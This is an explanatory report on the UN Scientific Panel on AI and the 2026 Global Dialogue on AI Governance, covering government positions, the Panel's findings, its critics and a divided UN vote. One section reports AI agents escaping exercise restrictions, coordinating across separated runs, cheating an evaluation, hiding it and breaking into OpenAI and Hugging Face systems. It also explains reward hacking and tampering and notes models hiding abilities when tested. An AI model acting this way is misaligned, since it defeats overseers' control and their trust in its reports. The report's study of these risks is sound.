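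The US delegate went much further, calling the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and telling the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press quoted Lauren Lovelace of the US mission as saying, "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." She also complained of "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

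That complaint has some basis. UN bodies screened the candidates, and the resolution required the publication of criteria but not of reasons for preferring one candidate to another. An independent appointment committee might have satisfied a government concerned mainly with procedure, but probably not this one, since Lovelace's main argument was that the UN should leave the subject alone.

### The American position and its critics

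The United States had let the resolution pass in August 2025. It could have opposed the Panel, since at the same meeting it forced a vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against. Four weeks later, on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the US position clear to the Security Council. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global ..." he said. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on how to deal with a future AI disaster.

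Kratsios gave his reasons in the same speech, which the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) transcribes. He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, holds back innovation, and makes it more likely that somebody will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He described worries about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations that endanger progress. He wanted citizens, cooperating statesmen and sovereign nations to guide the technology, and offered other countries American AI systems through an export programme. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* notes that the executive order behind the programme is meant to spread American standards and governance models along with the products. The administration therefore wants to influence how other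 countries govern AI through trade deals it negotiates itself.

In a February 2026 speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Kratsios applied the argument to the Global Dialogue by name, saying that such gatherings "maintain a general atmosphere of fear" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Lovelace had told the Assembly the same month that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

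The objection is wrong as a description of what governments had created. The Panel cannot set rules, the Dialogue cannot enforce any, and neither can stop an American company from releasing a model. The objection makes more sense as a prediction. Regulators abroad could base their laws on the Panel's findings, and American companies would have to obey those laws to sell there. A scientist in Russia or China may also find it hard to contradict her government, even if she formally serves in a personal capacity. But three members out of 40 cannot control a report, and the other members can publicly disagree with them.

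The European Union wanted much the same institutions that the United States rejected, provided they were independent. Denmark, speaking for the EU in August, said the agreement "sends a strong signal to the world" about the UN's relevance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU had prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue open to more than governments. The United Kingdom asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

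China went further in its support for the UN. Ma Zhaoxu, its executive vice foreign minister, told the Security Council in September that China wanted the UN to play "a central role in global AI governance". He also called for an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers", evidently referring to American export controls on chips. In February China's delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as "a core issue".

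The Group of 77 and China regretted that anyone had called a vote. In its statement that day, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for affordable finance, technology transfer and fair access to data, and said it expected the Panel to give impartial advice on access to AI as well as on its risks. Iraq had said on the group's behalf in August that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it had given up its main demands. Many of the 117 governments that voted for the Panel therefore wanted finance, technology and data, which its 40 unpaid scientists cannot provide.

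### The digital office and the proposed AI fund

Amandeep Gill, previously the technology envoy, heads the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies as an under-secretary-general and special envoy. The office does roughly what the AI Advisory Body wanted a small AI office to do, though it covers other technologies too. Besides helping to review the candidates, it coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which includes staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The zero draft had named the same three bodies, the office, the ITU and UNESCO.

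According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the Panel's science, and the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The staff could still have considerable influence. Members are unpaid and have other jobs, so they may ask the secretariat for help with substance as well as logistics, which the rules allow. There is also a risk that the secretariat will have too few staff, since the resolution provided no new money and the UN was already cutting posts.

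The digital office also leads the work on financing AI capacity in developing countries. States had requested voluntary financing options instead of a fund, and Guterres submitted these in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), dated 2 July. The aim was to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. This presumably means the least a country needs to use and govern AI for itself. The UN's tracker for the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks this milestone as completed, but the milestone was the submission of the report and did not require any donor to have paid.

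The Assembly did not create a fund in resolution 79/325 either. Some help was available outside the UN. China told the Security Council that it would provide 200 training and other capacity-building programmes on AI and the digital economy, and the United States offered its export packages. A government that accepts such help depends on the country providing it, whereas a common fund could let it choose its own suppliers. Donors have a reason to prefer direct aid, because including their own companies' products also wins those companies customers.

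Guterres was still asking for the fund in February 2026, at the New Delhi summit where Kratsios criticised the Dialogue. This time he asked for $3 billion to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). He said the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". The sum is 30 times the amount governments had deleted from the Compact. Divided equally among the members of the Group of 77 and China, it would give each about $22 million, enough for a training centre and a modest amount of computing. It is also nearly as large as the UN's proposed regular budget for 2027, and he was asking donors to give it voluntarily.

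## The Scientific Panel's first reports, 2026

The Scientific Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting on 3 March. Governments had in effect set this deadline by requiring the Panel to present its findings at the Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. The Panel's 40 members, who had never worked together before, decided they could not cover the whole subject in time and left the first full annual report until 2027.

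### How the members worked

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, explained its method to the General Assembly on 19 June. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), members formed seven working groups and joined those that best suited their expertise. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the text. In April the members met in Madrid, where they created a small editorial group to make urgent decisions, with at least one person from each working group. Most members attended two or three meetings a week. By July the Panel had held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person.

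As the 2025 resolution required, the Panel's members summarised existing research and ran no experiments. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed 386 references, including several duplicates. They include journal articles, preprints, test scores collected by the research group Epoch AI, and documents from AI companies. For the newest systems, the companies were often the main source. For example, the Panel's account of how well AI finds software flaws relies heavily on what Anthropic and Mozilla published about Anthropic's Mythos model. The Panel had little alternative because it cannot demand information from anyone.

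Members aimed for consensus and described the result as a broad agreement, without expecting every member to endorse every point. Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part, and that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". This suggests that some members wanted stronger warnings, although others may have found the agreed ones too strong. The report covers disputes among researchers, such as how much AI will add to economic growth, but not those among the members, so readers can't tell which findings were hardest to agree on.

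### The findings

The Panel found that AI was improving quickly, and perhaps faster than before. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, if leading systems could do one-hour tasks, those a year later could do tasks of roughly three to eight hours.

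Tests are also becoming less reliable. Some models were trained on the answers, and many now score almost perfectly on older tests. Models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and the Panel warned that they might then hide dangerous abilities.

Most of this development takes place in two countries. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of these models.

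The Panel found the clearest benefits in systems built for one task. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because clinics were already there to treat those who needed it. An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye showed why design matters. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, but this effect was smaller for those who had been given hints.

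The evidence on jobs is mixed. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ even more. One cautious forecast is that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent over ten years. In a full-automation scenario, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60 per cent towards zero. The Panel did not choose between the forecasts, but identified the distribution of the gains as the main unresolved question.

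The Panel reported that attackers could hide instructions in material that AI coding agents read, and trick widely used agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. AI also helps defenders: with advanced models, Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. AI's energy and water use is also growing, but the Panel found no standard way to measure it across a system's whole life.

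The chapter on human rights and democracy focused mainly on political persuasion. Additional training made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These models' false claims were as persuasive as their true ones. The Panel also cited a study of 37 countries that found language models portrayed governments with tighter control of the media more favourably, possibly because state media had shaped the training data.

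Many of the harms to individuals fall on people who had little say in how companies built AI systems. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but AI works well in only a small fraction of them. When researchers tested machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, it turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". At least 24 per cent of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and studies have found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions.

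The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company commitments. Few include a way to measure whether they work, so a government could adopt a dozen without knowing whether they had made its citizens safer.

### Evidence that arrives too late

The Panel's main warning to governments is about what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed. For example, a careful study of whether chatbots weaken teenagers' reasoning might take three years. By then, companies would have replaced the chatbots several times, and many of the teenagers would have left school. For more severe risks, there could be no clear proof until a disaster happens.

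When the report came out, Bengio said in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. He was describing the limits of knowledge, not predicting disaster. A government could reasonably conclude from his statement that precautions are worth some sacrifice, but not how much.

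Acting early is also risky, because a rule based on weak evidence may target the wrong problem and be hard to repeal, or it may delay a tool that would have saved lives. The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and described several ways to get evidence sooner. Testers can keep their questions private and use realistic tasks instead of quizzes, outside experts can get deeper access to models, and companies can report incidents after release. Measures like these are probably the best place for governments to start, because they are fairly cheap and improve the evidence for later decisions.

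The resolution forbids the Panel to prescribe policy, so Bengio and Ressa recommended none, but they also defended this approach. According to Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, the co-chairs presented the report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. A government that opposes regulation can use such a baseline without accepting anyone else's policies.

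The members did not always keep to this rule. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, that the Global Fund on AI proposed by Guterres "may help", and that a UN-based platform was a "promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. These recommendations are mild, and two of them support proposals from the UN, which created the Panel.

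### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Between May and July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of the restrictions on a series of cybersecurity exercises. Agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. The agents communicated across test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated in an evaluation and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period investigators examined.

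The Panel published its first thematic brief, which covered this incident, on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, and wider research. The Panel understands the 2025 resolution to provide for thematic briefs in addition to the annual report, so it could publish this one about two months after the incident ended instead of waiting for the 2027 annual report.

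In the press release, Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), members defined loss of control as a state in which people can no longer count on being able to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts by itself. Bengio named three conditions that could lead to it:

1. The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended.
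2. It is capable enough to pursue that goal.
3. Its environment allows it to do so.

All three came together during the incident, he said, "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The brief explains how ordinary training can produce the first condition. Developers reward a model for good results, and the model may learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent that gets a high score by finding the answer key learns that cheating works. In reward tampering, the system interferes with the process that produces the score. A more capable agent can find more loopholes and hide its actions better.

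The Panel drew two lessons. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping up with what AI could do. The second, more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide that they had done so. Better security would largely solve the problem if only the first lesson were true, but if the second is also true, future agents may study the new safeguards and plan around them.

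In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its web page on the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it gives no estimate of the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also says that stopping these agents does not show that humans will be able to control more capable ones. Both points are sound, because one incident is too little evidence to estimate a probability, and stopping today's agents is weak evidence that humans could control stronger ones.

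Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed that the agents had goals of their own. He thought the agent had simply cheated to do what people asked of it. "It's not gone rogue," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI first saw the incident mainly as a security problem, but later concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The disagreement is partly about words. The agents were trying to solve hard problems, as OpenAI wanted, but nobody at the company wanted them to attack another company or conceal their cheating.

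The choice of words also affects who gets the blame. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argued that such language could hinder official investigations by drawing attention away from the system's design and the decisions of OpenAI's managers. They were criticising AI companies and much of the public discussion, but their objection partly applies to the Panel too. "An environment that allows it" sounds like a natural condition, but OpenAI had built that environment. In the Panel's favour, its first lesson was about human security failures, and its job is to explain risks, while courts and regulators decide who is liable.

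The Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of protection. It presented these as options for governments and did not recommend policies. It pointed out that sharing reports across borders would help because no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these methods might not be enough once agents became more autonomous and harder to monitor.

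A later thematic brief, on AI capacity-building, is closer to what developing countries had asked for. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, listed on 20 November 2026, summarises the Panel's finding that countries do not need to develop the most advanced models to benefit from AI. Systems for specific tasks in health and farming have already produced documented benefits. But users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, so a model that is safe in English may not be safe in another language. A country can check this by writing its own tests with help from native speakers, which costs far less than building a model. The Panel has also planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

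### Comparison with the climate panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN Panel resembles two older sources of scientific advice: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and Bengio's International AI Safety Report, commissioned by countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

| | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text | How often it reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | The members | Every year, with briefs in between |
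| IPCC | Governments elect the leadership, which selects authors from nominations | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | A full assessment every six to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts contribute under the chair; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | The chair and the experts | About once a year |

Line-by-line approval commits governments to the IPCC's findings, but it is slow. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for the developing countries' bloc, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that disputes over climate policy have made approval harder. The UN Panel gave up government approval in exchange for speed and freedom. This seems right for AI, because at the rates the Panel reported, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double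 at least ten times during one IPCC cycle.

The difference from the International AI Safety Report is smaller. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the experts had full discretion over its content, much as the UN Panel's members have over theirs. The UN Panel often cites that report, including for the evidence dilemma, so ministers should not treat the same warning in both as two independent confirmations.

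The UN Panel has a wider scope than the International AI Safety Report, which deals with the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The Panel also reports on the benefits of systems built for one task, in areas such as health and farming. Its co-chairs answer governments' questions in the General Assembly. The Panel may also have more influence in countries that had no part in the Bletchley summit, since their governments could vote on its membership.

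### Criticism of the Panel's work

Oweke describes pressure from governments, companies and the UN on the Panel's independence. During the 2025 negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance on administration and governance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence and largely prevailed. Members have formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise can't remove the informal pressure on a scientist whose government pays for her laboratory, but the Panel's report does contain findings that powerful governments may dislike, including on AI surveillance, state control of the media and the concentration of computing power in the United States.

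Independence from companies is harder to secure. Four of the 40 members have their main job at large American technology firms, according to Oweke, and industry pays for much AI research. The Panel would have lost people who know how the newest systems work if it had excluded all company scientists, and four members cannot outvote the other 36. The Panel named its donors, as the resolution requires: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. None of them is an AI company. The remaining weakness is the evidence, because companies decide what to publish about their own systems.

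Oweke writes that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, and did not want its digital office to control the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, and staff from UN University helped with drafting. The drafting staff take instructions on content from the Panel, to protect its members' independence. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel was independent even of the UN. There is no sign that officials dictated the text, but the Panel's claim to independence would be more convincing if it had not praised a UN platform as a venue for future talks.

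In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) raised a different objection, that the Panel's definition of AI mentions neither objectives nor designers. The Panel described machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and learn from experience. Salvaggio compared this with the OECD's 2019 definition, which mentioned "human-defined objectives" and systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy, and with the EU's 2024 AI law, which also uses the word "designed". Salvaggio fears that governments will copy the Panel's omission into their policies.

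Salvaggio is right about the definition, which would have been better if it had mentioned the people who build AI and choose its aims. He is less convincing about the report as a whole because, as he acknowledges, the Panel wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the primary drivers of harm. It also warned that assurance of safety largely depends on the goodwill of developers. Salvaggio adds that warnings about AI's extreme power serve as free advertising for the industry, which may be so, but the warnings could still be true.

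The charge of haste has more support. The report mentions no outside expert review of its drafts and lists wider consultation among the next steps. It is also carelessly inconsistent. The summary states that more than 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the chapter on the economy puts the figure at roughly 60 per cent, for the United States alone, and starts from 1940. The mistake is small, but many officials will read only the summary. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". The Panel was open about these limits, and a polished assessment of the incident two years later would have been much less useful.

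Outside review would matter less if the Panel had detailed rules for its work. The IPCC's member governments agreed on procedures for conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The 2025 resolution requires members of the UN Panel to disclose their interests, but it does not specify who should write the remaining rules. The preliminary report has only two short paragraphs on how members produced it, which do not explain how the Panel settled disputes or whether anyone stepped aside because of a conflict of interest. Publishing detailed rules would answer more of the critics than another assurance of independence, and the Panel could do so without permission from governments.

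American officials had also complained in February that the selection of members was opaque, and limits on nationality did keep out some experts whom selection on scientific merit alone might have included. In her June briefing to the Assembly, Ressa said that scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and "arrived at the same place". Agreement among people with such different backgrounds makes the shared findings more credible, but it doesn't show that the selection was fair. Parts of the text also look like diplomacy. A passage on open AI models, for instance, names projects from France, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea without comparing their quality, and each of those countries has a member on the Panel. The main findings, however, rest on published studies that anyone can check, including governments that disagree with Guterres's choice of members.

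## The first Global Dialogue and the divided vote that followed, 2026

The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report to governments on 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Governments had nothing to adopt at the Dialogue, so they could disagree without voting. In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft resolution supporting both the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Many of the draft's opponents had accepted both bodies a year earlier.

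### The consultations

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, spent the first half of 2026 asking governments, companies, researchers and campaigners what the meeting should cover. They received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

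Capacity and safety conflict less than they seem to. Most UN members are developing countries, and a ministry without engineers can't check whether a chatbot is safe for children. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told ministers in Geneva that most of their countries could not yet test or audit AI systems on their own terms. The two priorities do compete for money and agenda time, though, and debating how to evaluate the most advanced models doesn't provide computing power to governments that need it.

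In the 2025 resolution, states had listed seven topics, which the co-chairs arranged under four themes:

1. The opportunities and wider effects of AI.
2. Divides between countries in access and capacity.
3. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
4. Human rights and human oversight.

The co-chairs also invited governments and others to apply to lead the thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported.

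### Two days in Geneva

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 other organisations. Other published totals range from 2,200 to 4,200, and the highest probably count everyone who registered. Guterres told the opening session that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, 30 more than the number that sent delegations.

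Ministers had three minutes each, and heads of state or government and speakers for groups of countries had five, after which the microphones switched off automatically. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, was still on the last of four requests when her time apparently ran out. The format let dozens of small countries put their views on record but left no time for speakers to respond to one another.

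In his speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres proposed, among other measures, an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system a child can reach. Companies should test the system for dangers to children before release, under independent oversight. They should not let it generate sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove such images. If a child shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a person who can help.

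He also asked large AI companies to disclose how much carbon their systems emit and how much water and land they use, and to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030. He wanted governments to agree on safety baselines for the most advanced systems and on how to evaluate their risks. He said machines could inform decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, but humans had to make them.

More than 20 governments had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, and Guterres promised to send the Assembly recommendations for a global AI fund shortly. Private investors had put nearly half a trillion dollars into AI infrastructure the previous year, and he called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.

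Guterres could announce a pledge without asking governments, but a company that ignores it loses little except perhaps some goodwill. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking for signatures and money.

In December 2025 the Assembly had asked UN agencies to map their AI training for developing countries, and on the second day the agencies presented an expanded public database, which should save officials some searching. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, they had found 623 initiatives by 66 UN entities, but only 87, or about one in seven, involved more than one entity. Most of the initiatives were tools or research, and comparatively few were training.

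### What governments wanted

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that her superior, Michael Kratsios, had warned in February against subjecting AI to "bureaucracies and centralised control". After that warning, American participation at any level had some value for the organisers.

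Roberto Viola of the European Commission spoke for the European Union. The EU warned of a "race to the bottom" in which developers pursue progress at any cost, according to the full statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. It wanted the Panel to work free of outside pressure and called its own approach "human-centric and grounded in international human rights law". Viola offered to share Europe's experience with rules that intervene only where the risk is high. The EU was still adjusting those rules and had just postponed its obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

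China's industry minister described the UN as the primary channel for global AI governance. He said every country had an equal right to develop AI and benefit from it, and presented Chinese open-source models as a way to lower the cost. He did not mention human rights. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, had earlier presented its findings on governance and cited China's help to developing countries as a good example. This was an awkward choice for a scientist serving in a personal capacity, though others might have chosen the same example.

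The Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group asked states to make capacity-building a permanent part of international cooperation, with technology transfer and shared access to data. It wanted them to act on the voluntary financing options that Guterres had presented in 2025, and to use the Dialogue to carry out commitments as well as exchange views. It also asked for better coordination within the UN.

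Zambia spoke for a smaller group, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China supports. Its members wanted the UN to play the central role in coordinating development cooperation. They objected to unilateral economic measures that break international law, a phrase China could apply to American limits on chip exports. They also asked countries to share risk-assessment tools and safety-test data, so the division between governments that wanted development and those that wanted safety was not complete.

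Some of the strongest demands for regulation came from small states. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that auditors could check and remedies that people could use. He also said that AI systems should not determine their own growth outside human authority. Lesotho's deputy prime minister said that many African countries had plenty of data but had not organised it well enough for AI, and proposed a framework to help them organise it. The Maldives, which has about half a million people, asked the leading AI countries to build the technology "as a bridge, not as a wall". Indonesia, a much larger country, summed up its position as "capacity before compliance".

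*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the written statements. The scholars found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77, the Group of Friends, Türkiye and Japan. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly. The Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* describes a separate appeal by an alliance of 41 countries to base AI governance firmly on international human rights law.

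The scholars concluded that governments disagree about whether AI governance needs a global approach based on human rights. They may well be right, but the omission of human rights from some statements is weak evidence for this. Uruguay didn't mention human rights when it delivered the Group of 77's statement, but did in its own, as did fellow members Indonesia, Qatar and Eswatini. A bloc of more than 130 countries tends to leave out whatever some members dislike. Japan didn't mention human rights either, but that hardly shows that it opposes them.

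### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas where they saw views converging. The first was that AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access. The second was that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, and that closing them takes sustained investment. The third was that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, should be a concern at every stage of an AI system's life. The fourth was that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

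A government could accept all of this without changing any policy. The co-chairs did not say how much should be invested or who should pay. Child protection is the most promising area, because several participants had already made specific proposals. Besides Guterres's pledge, France described an initiative on children's rights it was promoting through the G7, and UNESCO's director-general said his agency had begun to consider a new global standard for children and young people.

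The co-chairs also recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These differences cover most of what governments must settle before they can agree on rules. The summary is not binding, but governments did not have to approve it, so the co-chairs could report disagreements that negotiators might have removed.

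### Criticism and the case for the process

Civil society groups, companies and researchers met in Geneva immediately after the Dialogue, and the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists what they wanted. Participants asked the organisers to be more open about how they set the agenda and used the submissions, and to include the communities that AI affects "beyond symbolic participation". They also raised the lack of finance for poorer countries. Some wanted definite commitments, such as red lines that no AI system may cross and a principle that systems must remain controllable.

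Luisa Franco Machado, who runs a youth-led non-profit, had made a similar complaint from the floor. She asked everyone aged 30 or younger to stand, and counted perhaps 15 people. She said officials would rather govern young people's use of technology than the power of the companies that make it. A speaker for the Global Cities Hub, which links local governments to international organisations, complained that cities had no part in the discussion although they use AI every day and have data centres close by. A co-chair replied that the process had excluded nobody. That was a fair description of the invitations, but it did not answer the complaint about who had the money and time to come.

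The EJIL: Talk! article made a more basic criticism, that dialogues should be more than "concurrent monologues". It found that governments had said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. Part of the reason is that governments had barred the Dialogue from discussing military AI. In its view, access to technology was the one recurring theme on which the UN might secure commitments.

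The co-chairs defended the Dialogue mainly by saying that it included everyone. López said its credibility came from "an open and participatory process". IT-Online quotes Tammsaar as hoping it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. The comparison is generous to the Dialogue, since the states in San Francisco signed a treaty. Tammsaar repeated it in his opening speech, but he also set the more modest aim of understanding differences better rather than eliminating them. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, answered those who doubted that AI was the UN's business by quoting the Charter's commitment to cooperate on international economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems.

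The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) acknowledges that including everyone also makes agreement harder. Among the experts Brookings convened in late July, more than one called the Dialogue the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The favourable view seems right for a first meeting, but a second one that produced only speeches would be much harder to defend.

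### The vote on Russia's draft

The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved Russia's draft in late November 2026. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), reports 42 abstentions. By either count, more states opposed the draft or abstained than voted for it.

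Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored the draft with Russia. All but Burkina Faso had also sponsored Russia's failed amendment to the Pact for the Future in 2024. The text has 13 points and excludes military uses. States would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI in development, and express support for the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft's sentence on respecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems follows the American-led resolution of March 2024 almost word for word.

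Russia said the draft did not create duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few countries and corporations dictating to them. He accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay important decisions. According to a Russian state media report, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* (Алешин, 2026), the sponsors stressed that AI should not be a monopoly of selected states or companies. Cuba, which sided with Russia in the debate, said developing countries needed a real part in creating AI and setting its rules.

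The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. The United Kingdom pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

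Some developing countries were also dissatisfied. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money poorer countries would need to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

The draft still needed approval from the full Assembly, which was due to consider it in December, according to Коммерсантъ. The same states vote there, so the draft will probably pass unless many of them change their votes.

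### Why supporters of the Panel voted no
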